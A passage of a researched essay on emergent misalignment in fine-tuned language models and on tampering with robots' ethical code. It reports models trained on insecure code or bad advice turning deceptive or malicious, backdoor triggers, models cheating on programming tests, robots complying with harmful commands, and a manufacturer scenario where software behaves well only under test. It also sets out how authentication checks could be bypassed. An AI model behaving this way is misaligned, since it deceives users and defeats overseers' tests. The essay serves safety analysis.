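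The habit of writing insecure code was harder to remove than its side effects. The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. A developer who checked only the eight standard questions would have missed both problems.

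*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how quick the repair is. Its researchers also saw misalignment disappear after a few good examples, but most of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. When they made the lengths comparable, they could push models into and out of misalignment repeatedly. They conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied, and that part of it may reflect quirks of the datasets and tests. A brittle effect is easier to undo, but there is also less reason to expect the repair to last when a developer trains the model on something else.

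### Failed replications

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning 12 openly available models on insecure code made them more misaligned than fine-tuning them on secure code. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning for nearly all the models to check whether the effect was stable. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned both times. Three others did so in one of two runs, and the remaining seven never did.

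Those two models were among the three largest in the test, which fits Betley and colleagues' finding that more capable models are more susceptible. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds no clear relationship with size. It covers eight models and thirteen datasets, with only one training run for each of the 104 combinations. The 12-model test shows how much two runs of the same model can differ, so neither result establishes whether larger models are more susceptible.

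Other teams have readily produced the effect with written advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment in 26.8% of answers after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice, each based on 1,344 answers.

The choice of dataset probably explains much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues found more misalignment after training on every kind of bad advice than after training on insecure code, and the 12-model test used code. The format of the questions may also have contributed. When Betley and colleagues asked their questions in a template that looked like Python code, misalignment rose in all of their insecure-code models, including some that had seemed unaffected. A model that passes the ordinary test may therefore fail one that looks more like its training data.

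A single misalignment rate can also hide how a model misbehaves. Models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment but became more deceptive in other tests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* similarly finds, on a larger scale, that two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways, and that deception rises most consistently. Every model's answers in that study also became less coherent, so some of the damage is to competence rather than values.

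### Comparison with a sign reversal

| Case | What somebody edited | Size of the edit | How consistent the harm was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive shell-game robot | A line in the running program | One minus sign | The player lost every game |
| Language model, 2019 | The code that trained it | Two signs, from one bug | The model wrote only explicit text |
| Drug-design program | The score for toxicity | Little more than one sign | About 40,000 molecules, all untested |
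| GPT-4o with insecure code | The examples for further training | 6,000 examples | About 20% of answers to chosen questions |

Emergent misalignment differs from a reversed objective. A model with its objective's sign reversed would give the worst answer it could find every time, like the 2019 model. The GPT-4o trained on insecure code answered most of the test questions acceptably and typically still refused openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues describe its bad behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. In the warehouse robot example, this would be like drawing w afresh for each answer and getting a negative value about one time in five.

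This makes the harm less severe in any one conversation but harder to detect. The aggressive robot fails its first trial, but a model that misbehaves in 20% of its answers has about an 11% chance of giving ten good answers in a row. If the rate is 1%, a tester needs about 300 questions for a 95% chance of seeing a bad answer. The eight questions in the original experiment were ones that might bring out bad answers, so the rate in ordinary use could well be lower than 20%.

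The effects of a small change are also harder to predict in a language model. The loss from an edit to the warehouse robot's objective can't exceed 2ε, and an engineer can work out ε from the code. No one can write down a language model's objective before or after fine-tuning, so ε can't be calculated. Even specialists didn't foresee emergent misalignment, and they still can't tell whether a particular dataset causes it without training a model on it and testing the result.

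### Robots that run on learned models

Developers now use learned models to control robots in two main ways. A language model can plan the steps of a task and leave the movements to other software, or a vision-language-action model can produce the movements directly from camera images and an instruction.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of emergent misalignment on either kind of robot. Such a test would involve fine-tuning a robot's model on one narrow harmful task and then observing how the robot treats people in unrelated situations. Narrow training can make language models broadly harmful, but we can't say that it does the same to robots.

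The closest experiment used a model that handles images but doesn't control a robot. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They asked it ordinary questions about unrelated pictures. Another model scored three answers to each question for harm from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the highest score. These scores averaged about 71, up from about 1 before the training. On questions without pictures, the average after training was 41.

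These are scores for the worst of three answers, so we can't compare them with the 20% for GPT-4o. With a smaller adapter, the score was 39 with pictures but only about 1 without them, so a text-only safety test would have found almost no misalignment. Gulati and Raval also report that 10% harmful data was enough for a score of 39.12. However, they give the same score and margin of error for the smaller adapter with fully harmful data, so one of the figures may be a copying mistake. Further training on harmless examples reduced the misalignment but didn't remove it.

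Robots also have a more basic problem that can arise without harmful training. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that language models that refuse a harmful request in conversation don't always refuse it when they control a robot. The experiment was small and used one wording for each task, but the result is plausible because the models' safety training consists largely of text. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) notes that none of the models it evaluates has documented training for safe planning in the physical world.

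*HazardArena* (2026) reports results for two vision-language-action models trained only on safe tasks. Both completed hazardous tasks almost as often as safe ones. One completed 25% of safe tasks and 22% of hazardous ones, and the other completed 36% and 33%. When the researchers added examples of refusing to the training data, the models completed only 1% and 4% of the hazardous tasks and did the safe tasks as well as before. A modest change to the training examples can evidently make a robot much safer as well as less safe.

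Like the Asimov robot with its threshold set to 0, the models in that test were indifferent rather than hostile, because a person's safety had no visible effect on what they did.

Someone could also give a robot a harmful habit on purpose. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, corrupting a small share of the training demonstrations can plant a hidden behaviour in a robot that still does its normal tasks well. Betley and colleagues similarly trained language models that became misaligned only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message. But a planted behaviour stays narrow, so it doesn't show that a robot with one bad habit would develop others.

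Emergent misalignment may carry over to robots, because many vision-language-action models are built on language models and may inherit the same malicious characters. But *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* finds that misalignment spreads easily from one topic to another and much less from one kind of task to another. Gripping a cup is a very different task from giving medical advice, so a robot whose language model had learned from bad advice might say malicious things and still hand over the cup safely.

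A robot that learned a harmful habit from demonstrations of movement might show the misalignment in its movements and hardly at all in conversation, which would be more dangerous than the reverse. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) separates faults in a robot's reasoning from faults in its actions, and adds a third kind, in which the robot makes a sensible plan and then does something else. Asking a robot about ruling the world can reveal only the first kind. A proper test would repeat Betley and colleagues' comparisons with a robot, training one group of models on demonstrations that secretly harm the user, one on the same movements made at the user's request, and one on harmless demonstrations. Researchers would then have to watch what each robot did around people in tasks it had never practised.

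## Whether the risk can be contained, and whether such robots should be built

The shell game led Vanderelst and Winfield to doubt whether anyone should give explicit ethics to robots that people's safety depends on, such as driverless cars. Their argument has six steps:

1. To help people, a robot needs a model of what they want and how they will react.
2. The robot can use the same model to harm them.
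3. Very little code separates helping from harming.
4. That code is an easy target.
5. No protection for it is certain to work.
6. Safety-critical robots should therefore not contain it.

The experiment supports the claims about models and code, though only for one small program. It provides no evidence about security, because nobody tried to break into the robot.

### Ordinary robots predict people too

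Some machines can help people without information about what those people want. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) describes an automated factory where the only ethical concern is that the machines stop when someone walks onto the production floor. The system may have difficulty recognising a person, but once it does, it only has to follow a simple rule. Cave and colleagues think a machine needs ethical reasoning when nobody can write a complete rule in advance. For example, a care robot may have to weigh a patient's health against her right to refuse treatment, in more situations than its designers could list.

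Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, describe three cases where it isn't enough for a machine to avoid causing harm. Someone may get hurt unless the machine acts, one person's safety may conflict with another's, or a person's safety may conflict with something else she values, such as her independence. Only the last case clearly requires a model of the person's wishes. The robot at the hole rescued its proxy human by predicting where the proxy would go, without any information about what it wanted.

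A robot without ethical rules can also use its predictions to harm people. To avoid a pedestrian, a driverless car has to predict where she will walk, and the same forecast would help it hit her. Suppose its route planner gives each path a penalty that increases as the path gets closer to a pedestrian. Reversing the sign of that penalty would make the car steer toward her, although few people would call the planner an ethical agent.

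Vanderelst and Winfield accept that intruders can hack cars that have no explicit ethics, but say that such cars are far harder to turn into weapons. This seems right if an intruder would have to steer each car himself, but it seems wrong if the car already has a planner with a penalty for hitting people. In that case, the danger comes from having an objective that includes people, whether or not anyone calls it ethics.

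An ethical robot may model people's wishes, beliefs and trust better than other robots do, which would help it mislead people more than it would help it physically injure them. But businesses already have other reasons to build such models. Vanderelst and Winfield mention that software agents compete with people on behalf of the companies that made them.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) sets out the views of eight writers on machine ethics. One of them, the philosopher Erica Neely, points out that people can misuse almost any object. Somebody could drop a heavy object out of a window onto a passer-by, yet we don't require all objects to be light.

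Her comparison leaves out scale. A person has to aim each heavy object, but one altered software update could change thousands of robots that aim themselves. Cave and colleagues raise a similar concern about accidental errors, since even a minor one can do serious damage when a large manufacturer's cars repeat it worldwide.

### Is the ethics code an easy target?

When a good machine differs only slightly from a bad one, the danger depends on how likely the error is and how much harm it would do. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, gives the example of a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 to get 34. It is very close to a calculator that gets −34, but nobody worries about this, because engineers just try to prevent the error.

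The difference may also be this small only because of how Vanderelst and Winfield wrote their program. They call the difference subtle "in our implementation". A reader who commented on Winfield's August 2016 blog post noted that qualification and expected real robots to have ethics in several subsystems instead of one function. Another reader asked whether the edit would be so easy in compiled code, the form in which most programs run. Someone with only the compiled version must first find the right instruction among perhaps millions.

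Winfield repeats in *Responses to a Critique* that a few lines of ethical rules form a "single point of vulnerability". How much this helps an attacker depends on what he can already do. An attacker who can replace all the software can make any robot harmful, so he doesn't need a short edit. He may still save effort with an ethical robot, because it already makes the predictions he needs.

A short edit is more useful to someone with limited access, such as a technician who can change one settings file. A short edit is also more likely to happen by accident, since a single typing error may be enough.

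Concentrating the ethics in one place has advantages too. An inspector can read a few lines carefully, and engineers can test them against every outcome that the robot is likely to predict. An Ethical Layer may also protect a robot from some attacks. If an intruder can send the robot orders but can't edit its code, a layer that puts people's safety first will block the harmful ones, while an ordinary robot might obey. Cave and colleagues allow that ethical reasoning might make existing systems more resilient, or might itself be especially easy to corrupt.

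Winfield notes that people could also "game" an ethical robot by tricking it into misbehaving. Protecting the code would not prevent this. In the shell game, one false message would be enough. If someone told the unaltered ethical robot that the wrong button was correct, it would behave exactly like the aggressive one, and the player would again lose every game.

### Who might change the robot, and what could stop them

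Vanderelst and Winfield consider three sources of harmful changes: a dishonest manufacturer, a user or technician who chooses bad settings, and an intruder. Cave and colleagues add coding errors. In the table, we assess six protections against each source, and we explain our reasons below.

| Protection | Dishonest manufacturer | User or technician | Intruder | Accidental bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
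| Fixed settings | None | Strong | Weak | None |
| Encryption with a digital signature | None | Strong | Strong until someone steals the key | Detects damaged files only |
| Authentication server | None if the manufacturer runs it | Strong | Strong until someone steals the key or takes over the server | Can withdraw a faulty version |
| Independent safety channel | Only if somebody else supplies it | Strong against physical harm | Strong against physical harm, if truly separate | Strong against physical harm, if truly separate |
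| Checks spread through the controller | None | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate, if the checks share no code |
| Objective designed to survive a sign reversal | None | Weak | Weak | Strong against some reversals |

### Manufacturers, users and technicians

A dishonest manufacturer is the hardest case to guard against because it controls almost all the protections. It chooses the fixed settings, holds the encryption keys and can approve its own altered code. Vanderelst and Winfield mention the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A manufacturer could similarly program a robot to behave well only when it appeared to be in a laboratory.

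Vanderelst and Winfield see no technical remedy for this risk. They expect the fear of being found out to discourage manufacturers, with some help from ethical standards. An independent safety channel could partly contain the risk if another company supplied it and the manufacturer couldn't switch it off. Even then, it would do little to stop a sales robot from subtly steering customers towards expensive products, because nobody would be physically hurt.

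Users and technicians are much easier to guard against. Vanderelst and Winfield recommend hard-coding the ethics so that neither group can adjust them. This prevents anyone in those groups from choosing a bad setting, but the robot loses the adaptability of a separate Ethical Layer. For many robots, it seems better to let users choose among a few settings that the designers have tested and have the robot reject all others.

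Making a robot's ethical settings unchangeable does not correct a mistake that was there from the start, and it may prevent the designers from correcting that mistake later.

### Intruders

Vanderelst and Winfield consider hacking the most serious risk. They imagine someone changing the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars at once. The general concern about robot security is realistic, because in the past two years researchers have found flaws in commercial robots that could let outsiders take control of them.

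One of their suggestions is to put the ethical rules behind strong encryption, which scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. But encryption alone doesn't stop a person from changing the file. With some common methods, flipping one bit of the scrambled file flips the same bit of the decrypted file. Computers usually store the sign of a number such as 1.0 in a single bit, so an intruder who knew where the robot kept the weight on a person's outcome could change it from 1 to −1 without the key.

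A digital signature prevents this. The manufacturer uses a secret key to calculate the signature from the file, and the robot rejects any file that doesn't match its signature. But an intruder who can rewrite the program that checks signatures can remove the check, so the check has to run on hardware that the rest of the software can't alter.

They also suggest an authentication server. As Winfield described it in 2016, the robot makes a secure call to this server and receives a cryptographic "ethics ticket", which it uses to switch on its ethical functions. The server's operator can withdraw approval from a faulty version everywhere at once. But the server is also a very valuable target for intruders, because whoever controls it could approve altered rules for every robot.

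Both suggestions work only if the check covers the whole program. If it covered only the ethical rules, an intruder could edit the next step so that the robot selects the action with the lowest score instead of the highest. The rules would still pass the check, but the ethical shell-game robot would behave like the aggressive one. A reader of Winfield's post similarly suggested that the server should check the whole system for hacking, not just its ethics. Even a check of the whole program wouldn't catch a false message about which button is correct, since the message isn't part of the program.

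Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that either measure would stop the most determined hackers, who might steal the keys. They are probably right, but the same is true of the software in banks and aircraft. Whether a robot is too dangerous to use depends on how often its protections would fail and how much harm would follow, not only on whether they can fail.

### A separate safety channel

One reader of Winfield's post proposed a second processor that detects people nearby and predicts whether the robot's next movements would harm them. If so, it would shut down the motors through a direct connection. An intruder would have to defeat both processors, and a mistake in one might not occur in the other.

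The benefit of a safety channel depends on how separate it is from the main program. Suppose the main program has a dangerous fault once in 1,000 days of use, and the safety channel fails to stop one in 1,000 of these faults. If the failures are independent, people are in danger once in a million days. But if a tenth of the faults affect both systems, perhaps because they share a camera, people are in danger about once in 10,000 days.

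This kind of channel would not have helped in the shell game, because neither altered robot put anyone in physical danger. The reader also suggested further "ethical firewalls" that would predict whether an action would deceive someone. These would need accurate information about the facts and a prediction of what the person was likely to believe, so they would contain the same kind of model that makes the ethical robot risky.

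A safety channel can also prevent a rescue. In the example of the hole, a processor that blocked every harmful movement would prevent the low-speed collision that saves the person. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson give a similar case in *Responses to a Critique*, in which a robot looking after a small child should push him over to keep him from running in front of a car.

Adam Poulsen, another contributor, accepts this cost and argues that built-in safety should always override a robot's ethical decisions. He describes an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls, to respect their independence. If the user is about to hit something, the wheelchair locks the controls and drives itself again. Someone who altered its ethical rules could make it ignore the user's wishes, but couldn't make it run into people as long as the safety system worked. This seems a good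 design for a wheelchair, because it rarely needs to rescue anyone.

### Spreading the checks

A third reader suggested building ethics into all of a robot's behaviour, from motor control to high-level decisions. Suppose a robot acts only when five separate checks all approve. If an intruder reverses one check, that check approves harmful actions and rejects helpful ones. The other four still reject the harmful actions, so the robot does nothing. The intruder would have to reverse all five to make the robot do harm.

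Requiring an action to pass five checks makes the robot hesitate more often. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of good actions, and these errors are independent, the five together reject about 4.9%. The protection disappears if all the checks use the same function to decide whether a person is safe, because a single edit to that function would reverse them all.

Spreading the ethics out also makes them harder for people to read and test. It doesn't guarantee protection either, as the effects of narrow fine-tuning on language models show.

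### Accidental bugs and reversed objectives

Signatures and authentication servers offer little protection against programming mistakes, because the manufacturer may approve the faulty version without noticing the mistake. Yudkowsky proposes choosing an objective that is less dangerous if something reverses its sign.

Yudkowsky is concerned with extremely powerful AI and outcomes worse than death. If an AI's objective contained a complete description of human values, a single error that put a minus sign in front of that description would make the AI try to create the worst possible world.

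He first considers adding a decoy. The objective would treat a harmless event, such as writing a particular string of characters on a piece of paper, as the worst thing that could happen. An AI with a reversed objective would then fill the universe with those pieces of paper, which would still be a catastrophe, but not one worse than death.

We can try the idea on the warehouse robot, with the weight on the person's outcome set to 1. Its actions score from 11 for sharing the shelf to −11 for misleading her. Suppose we add a pointless action, such as flashing its lights in a certain pattern, and score it −20. The normal robot never does this. If a bug reverses the whole objective, flashing scores 20 and misleading scores 11, so the robot flashes its lights and harms nobody.

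The decoy fails if the bug reverses only the weight on the person's outcome. Flashing still scores −20, while taking her parts scores 12, so the robot takes them. The decoy also does nothing if the weight falls to 0. It protects against one specific mistake, but not against a person who understands how it works.

Yudkowsky rejects the decoy for a different reason. He argues that a very capable AI would leave it out of any successor it designed, since the strange event is a danger only because the AI's own objective mentions it. As a fix, he suggests choosing an event that would happen occasionally anyway. His objection doesn't apply to the warehouse robot, which can't redesign itself.

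Another suggestion, from a reader of Winfield's post, was to combine the score for ethics with a score for effectiveness. A reversed robot would then prefer harmful actions that don't work if it adds the scores, but not if it multiplies them, as in an ordinary calculation of expected benefit. Suppose firmly pointing to the wrong button scores −1 for ethics and 0.9 for effectiveness, and vaguely waving at it scores −1 and 0.1. Adding the scores gives −0.1 and −0.9, so the reversed robot waves vaguely and the player may well ignore it. Multiplying them gives −0.9 and −0.1, so the reversed robot points firmly.

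Adding therefore gives the desired protection, but it makes the normal robot worse. A slightly harmful action that is sure to work might score −0.2 + 1 = 0.8, while a helpful action that probably won't work might score 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the robot would choose the harmful one.

Yudkowsky's preferred solution is an AI that doesn't represent the worst outcomes at all. The people who label its training examples could give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". If the AI's objective were reversed, it might still kill people, but it wouldn't have the information to find something worse.

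This makes sense for the extreme outcomes he has in mind, but it doesn't suit a rescue robot. If the robot at the hole gave every injury the same score, a reversed version would no longer prefer the person's death to a bruise. But the normal version would have no reason to bump into her, and she would fall in. A robot must be able to tell two harms apart to choose the lesser, and a reversed robot can use the same information to choose the greater.

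### What should happen when authentication fails?

In their 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield propose that an authentication failure should disable the whole robot. In their 2018 paper, the robot keeps running after a failure but without explicit ethical behaviour. They don't explain the change.

In the shell game, disabling only the robot's ethics would have had the same result as disabling the robot completely. The assistant starts each trial without a goal, so it would stand still in both cases and the player would win half the time. The results would differ for a robot with a goal of its own. If the robot at the hole lost only its ethics, it would continue to its goal and leave the proxy human to fall in. Disabling the robot completely wouldn't save the proxy human either, but it would stop the robot from doing anything harmful itself.

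A sudden shutdown of a car on a motorway could kill people, so it would be much safer for the car to keep driving with ordinary collision avoidance and no explicit ethics. But if a care robot that decides whether to respect a patient's refusal of medicine kept working without its ethics, it might pester her or ignore whether she took the medicine. It would be better for that robot to stop and call a nurse.

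The 2018 response is reasonable only if the robot is acceptably safe without explicit ethics. If it is, the ethics are optional, which makes it easier to argue for leaving them out. If it isn't, an intruder can make the robot unsafe without forging a ticket, by blocking its connection to the server and waiting for it to drop its ethics. Under the 2016 response, blocking the connection would shut the robot down, which is usually less harmful but could still leave a patient without help.

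Authentication will also fail without an attack. If each robot in a fleet of 10,000 loses its connection 0.1% of the time, about ten are disconnected at any moment. A ticket that lasted a day would get them through most of these gaps. If it expired, the robot could finish anything that would be dangerous to interrupt, go to a safe place and refuse new tasks. A car, for example, could pull over. This approach would avoid the worst results of both published responses, although an intruder could still use altered code until the ticket expired.

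### How Winfield changed his mind

Winfield first faced the question in 2014, when the BBC presenter Justin Webb asked him whether someone who could make an ethical robot could also make an unethical one. He said yes, but he writes that he didn't then realise how easy it would be.

In August 2016, after the shell-game experiment, Winfield still thought people should build ethical robots. He believed the benefits far outweighed the risks, and that for driverless cars there might be no choice. He proposed to address the danger by making the robots' ethics impossible to hack. The preprint also supported ethical robots, but said that engineering couldn't prevent their misuse and that governments would have to regulate them.

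By February 2018 he had changed his mind. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he wrote that he was no longer sure the benefits outweighed the risks, and that he had very serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into real safety-critical robots, even with strong ethical governance.

The experiment was the same for both verdicts, but the 2018 paper added a discussion of dishonest manufacturers, adjustable settings and hackers. His change of mind therefore rests on a judgement about security, and it's hard to say whether he was right without estimating how much the ethics code would add to the harm from an attack.

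An invented example shows how much depends on that estimate. Suppose explicit ethics prevents 20 serious injuries a year in a fleet of cars, an intruder takes over the fleet once every 50 years, and a takeover of ordinary cars would seriously injure 400 people. If a takeover of cars with explicit ethics would injure 600, the ethics is responsible for the extra 200, an average of 4 a year, which is far fewer than the 20 it prevents. If the takeover would injure 2,000, the ethics adds an average of 32 injuries a year and does more harm than good. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that the extra harm would be large, but they don't estimate it, and nobody has measured the benefit either.

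In 2019, Winfield defended research on ethical robots but remained sceptical about using them. He says in Poulsen and colleagues that he wants to learn whether a machine can model moral behaviour and what this would require. He thought it premature to call for a halt to the commercial development of explicit ethical agents, because the only ones at the time were a few laboratory prototypes. He doubted that explicit ethics would make people trust robots more, and thought it more important for robots to explain themselves, for example by answering an elderly person who asks, "what would you do if I fell down?"

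A robot's ethical explanations of its behaviour would help people notice when it had changed, if the explanations were true. Cave and colleagues warn that an altered robot that was good at giving such explanations could persuade people to accept its harmful behaviour.

### Should anyone build them?

Winfield's 2019 comments were part of a wider debate about artificial moral agents, machines that make moral judgements without a person's direct input. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) that the usual reasons for building them, such as preventing harm and winning public trust, are inadequate.

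Their main alternative is to make machines safe instead of moral. They point out that a machine can work in a morally serious situation without having a moral role. One example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is at risk of a heart attack, while a human operator makes the final decision. They add that almost any machine can hurt someone, and nobody thinks a toaster needs moral reasoning for that reason.

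Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster doesn't need to be a moral agent, but they favour building moral agents for some purposes, depending on what the machine does and where. They say a safe robot won't push you into a river, but it won't try to pull you out either. They also argue that a person can't always make the final decision, since an emergency in a self-driving car leaves no time to consult anyone.

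Van Wynsberghe and Robbins suggest limiting where machines can operate, as with AlphaGo, a program whose moves are hard to predict but which only plays the board game Go. Robbins later developed this into the idea of "envelopment". Formosa and Ryan illustrate it with a dishwasher, which can't hit anybody because it works inside a closed box.

Envelopment would also limit the harm from tampering, whoever was responsible, because a confined machine can't reach many people. This makes it more broadly useful than any of the protections in the table. But envelopment rules out much of what people want robots to do. Formosa and Ryan object that confining driverless cars to special zones would leave people exposed to more dangerous human drivers everywhere else.

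Formosa and Ryan answer nine objections to moral agents, but tampering isn't one of them. This gap matters most for driverless cars, which they use as a leading example. A car can kill people, and manufacturers can update thousands of cars at once. Cars would need explicit ethics to choose between victims when harm is unavoidable, but such choices are probably rare. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to *Responses to a Critique*, thinks the law should settle these choices and the cars should comply without moral reasoning of their own. An intruder could still change the compliance rule, but the car wouldn't need a general model of what people value.

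The case for explicit ethics is stronger for care robots. Poulsen argues that there aren't enough human carers and that good care depends on each patient's values, so a care robot has to make ethical decisions as it works. He wouldn't give the same freedom to a surgical robot, because a change of plan during an operation could injure the patient. The Andersons would let machines act alone only where experts agree on what is right.

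Some critics object to the whole idea of moral machines. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* questions how these machines would achieve the social equality and better human morality that their supporters promise. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that artificial agents can't act for the right reasons, because they lack the experience that would make those reasons meaningful to them. This may be a good reason not to call a robot virtuous, but it doesn't affect the risk of tampering, since the aggressive shell-game robot misled the player into losing without having any reasons of its own.

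A slow, light care robot with a separate safety system can do less physical damage than a car, and it would use its ethical reasoning every day. But it also spends time alone with people who may trust it and be easy to mislead, and a safety system that monitors for collisions won't detect bad advice. It may be more useful to let a nurse or relative see what the robot has recommended and have a person confirm any advice that could do serious harm.

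## What certifying a robot's ethics would have to cover

A hospital that wanted a care robot of this kind could hardly check its ethics alone. It would probably rely on certification, in which an independent body examines one version of a system and states that it meets certain requirements. For an ethical robot, the certifier could claim any of four things:

- The robot's rules or objective are acceptable.
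- Its code follows them.
- The robot in the hospital runs the code that the certifier examined.
- This will remain true for as long as the certificate lasts.

A robot can pass some of these checks and fail others. The aggressive shell-game robot follows its objective perfectly, so a certificate that covered only the code would be accurate but wouldn't show whether the robot behaves ethically. Few research prototypes currently meet even that limited standard. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, report that most work on machine ethics is evaluated informally or not at all, and that very few projects offer a formal proof.

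### Are the rules acceptable?

A test of a robot's ethics needs right answers to compare the robot's answers with. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* suggests taking them from experts in ethics, because a majority of the public might be mistaken or self-serving. The survey also argues that disagreement about hard dilemmas matters less in practice if machines decide only everyday questions.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that turns experts' judgements into a general principle. One example is a car that can take over from its driver. An ethicist scores taking over and not taking over on five duties: preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. If a driver weaves in and out of the lane on an empty road, taking over scores 2 points more for staying in lane and 2 points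 less for autonomy. In this case, the ethicist prefers taking over. The program then looks for conditions that the preferred option meets in every case and the rejected option meets in none.

After four cases, GenEth prefers an option if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It scores at least 1 point more for preventing a collision.
- It scores at least 1 point more for staying in lane.
- It scores at most 1 point less for staying in lane, at most 1 less for autonomy, and at most 3 less for preventing harm.

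This principle agrees with the ethicist in all four cases. But Anderson and Anderson also list a case in which a person is in front of the car and the driver hasn't braked. Not taking over scores 2 points more than taking over for autonomy, the same for staying in lane, and 2 points less for preventing harm. This meets the principle's last condition, so the car would let the driver hit the person. GenEth would correct the principle once an ethicist entered this case, but until then nothing would show that it was wrong. A certificate based on expert judgement should therefore list the cases that the experts considered.

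The Andersons check such principles with an ethical Turing test. As Dyoub and Lisi describe it, the machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its choices match the ethicist's. The test would easily detect a reversed objective, because a machine that always preferred the worse of two options would disagree with the ethicist almost every time.

The test is less likely to catch errors that affect only a few situations. Suppose it has 50 dilemmas and a pass mark of 90%. A robot could choose wrongly in five and still pass, even if those were the only five in which someone could die. The test also requires the robot only to identify the preferable action, so it wouldn't reveal an edit that made the robot identify the best action and then carry out the worst.

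Ethicists also disagree, though Anderson and Anderson expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat each other. They advise keeping machines out of contested decisions, and a certifier could follow that advice by limiting the certificate to certain tasks. For example, it might cover reminding a patient to take her medicine but not deciding whether to override her refusal.

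A mathematical proof can't settle whether a robot's ethical rules are acceptable. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, describe a program that ranks ethical properties by number, with protecting life at 100, truthfulness at 50 and privacy at 40. If an attacker asks where a person is, the ranking favors a lie, because the truth would endanger a life. If somebody typed 150 instead of 50 for truthfulness, the ranking would favor revealing the person's location, and a formal check would confirm that this was correct under the edited ranking. Drechsler and Plump stress that a proof holds only for the chosen rules and model of the world and is not a proof of "the correct ethics".

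### Proving that the code follows the rules

Once someone has chosen the rules, model checking can help show that a program follows them. A model checker checks whether any state that a model of the program can reach breaks a stated property, while an ordinary test tries only some of these states.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied this method to the robot at the hole. The number of states had to be finite, so they replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares and put the hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square in one step, and two simulated people each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step.

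The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. Dennis and colleagues then proved the weaker property that if the robot detected that a person was in danger and had a safe path to them, that person didn't fall.

In the grid model used by Dennis and colleagues, one of the two people never fell and the other fell about 72% of the time, because the robot's first move took it to a far corner. At least one person was therefore always safe on the grid, but the physical robot rescued at least one in only about 58% of runs. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the grid's crudeness. A certifier would have to treat the proof as applying only to the grid and not to the physical arena.

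Their other proof didn't depend on any particular surroundings. They gave the decision code four abstract actions and let each have any combination of four bad outcomes: the person in the hole, the robot in the hole, the person in a collision, and the robot in a collision. This makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. In all 65,536 cases, the robot chose an action that put the person in the hole only if every other action did so too.

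This proof would catch an edit to the code that made the robot pick the most harmful action, because the checker would quickly find a case where the robot chose the hole although a harmless action was available. But the proof assumes that the simulator's predictions are good enough and that someone has already chosen the right priorities.

The proof is also about a different program from the one the robot ran. The checker works on Java, so Dennis and colleagues had to rewrite the robot's Python code. The physical robots added up weighted scores. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* reports that the verification converted this scoring into logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and who suffered it. Changing one of the original weights would therefore not have affected the proof.

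Bremner and colleagues narrowed this gap in their version of the Asimov robot. They wrote its ethical rules in a restricted form of Python that software can convert automatically into a model for the checker. They checked one property for each of Asimov's laws. For the First Law, they checked that the robot only chooses a task that puts the person in significant danger if the alternative is no safer for her.

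With two possible tasks, each check took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three tasks, the researchers gave up after a week. They succeeded only after assuming that comparisons between tasks were consistent, so that if task A is safer than B, and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. Each check then covered about 1.7 million states and took between 64 and 76 hours. Without that assumption, the checker also found cases where the robot chose no task.

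The assumption is reasonable, since distances behave this way. The growth is more worrying, because adding one task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400, and even the shell-game robot has five actions.

### The edits that a proof can miss

Bremner and colleagues' proof takes the comparisons between tasks as inputs. A separate Python function works out which of two tasks leaves the person closer to danger, and the checker tries every answer the function could give without checking which answer is right. If someone reversed the comparison inside the function, the robot would prefer tasks that leave the person closer to danger, and all the proofs would still hold.

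This mistake is easy to make. Bremner and colleagues' manuscript uses a symbol to mean that one task is preferable to another, but its formal definition of the symbol reverses the signs. Under that definition, the preferable task is the one that leaves the person nearer to danger. Their robot did rescue the proxy human, so the error is presumably in the notation and not in the code.

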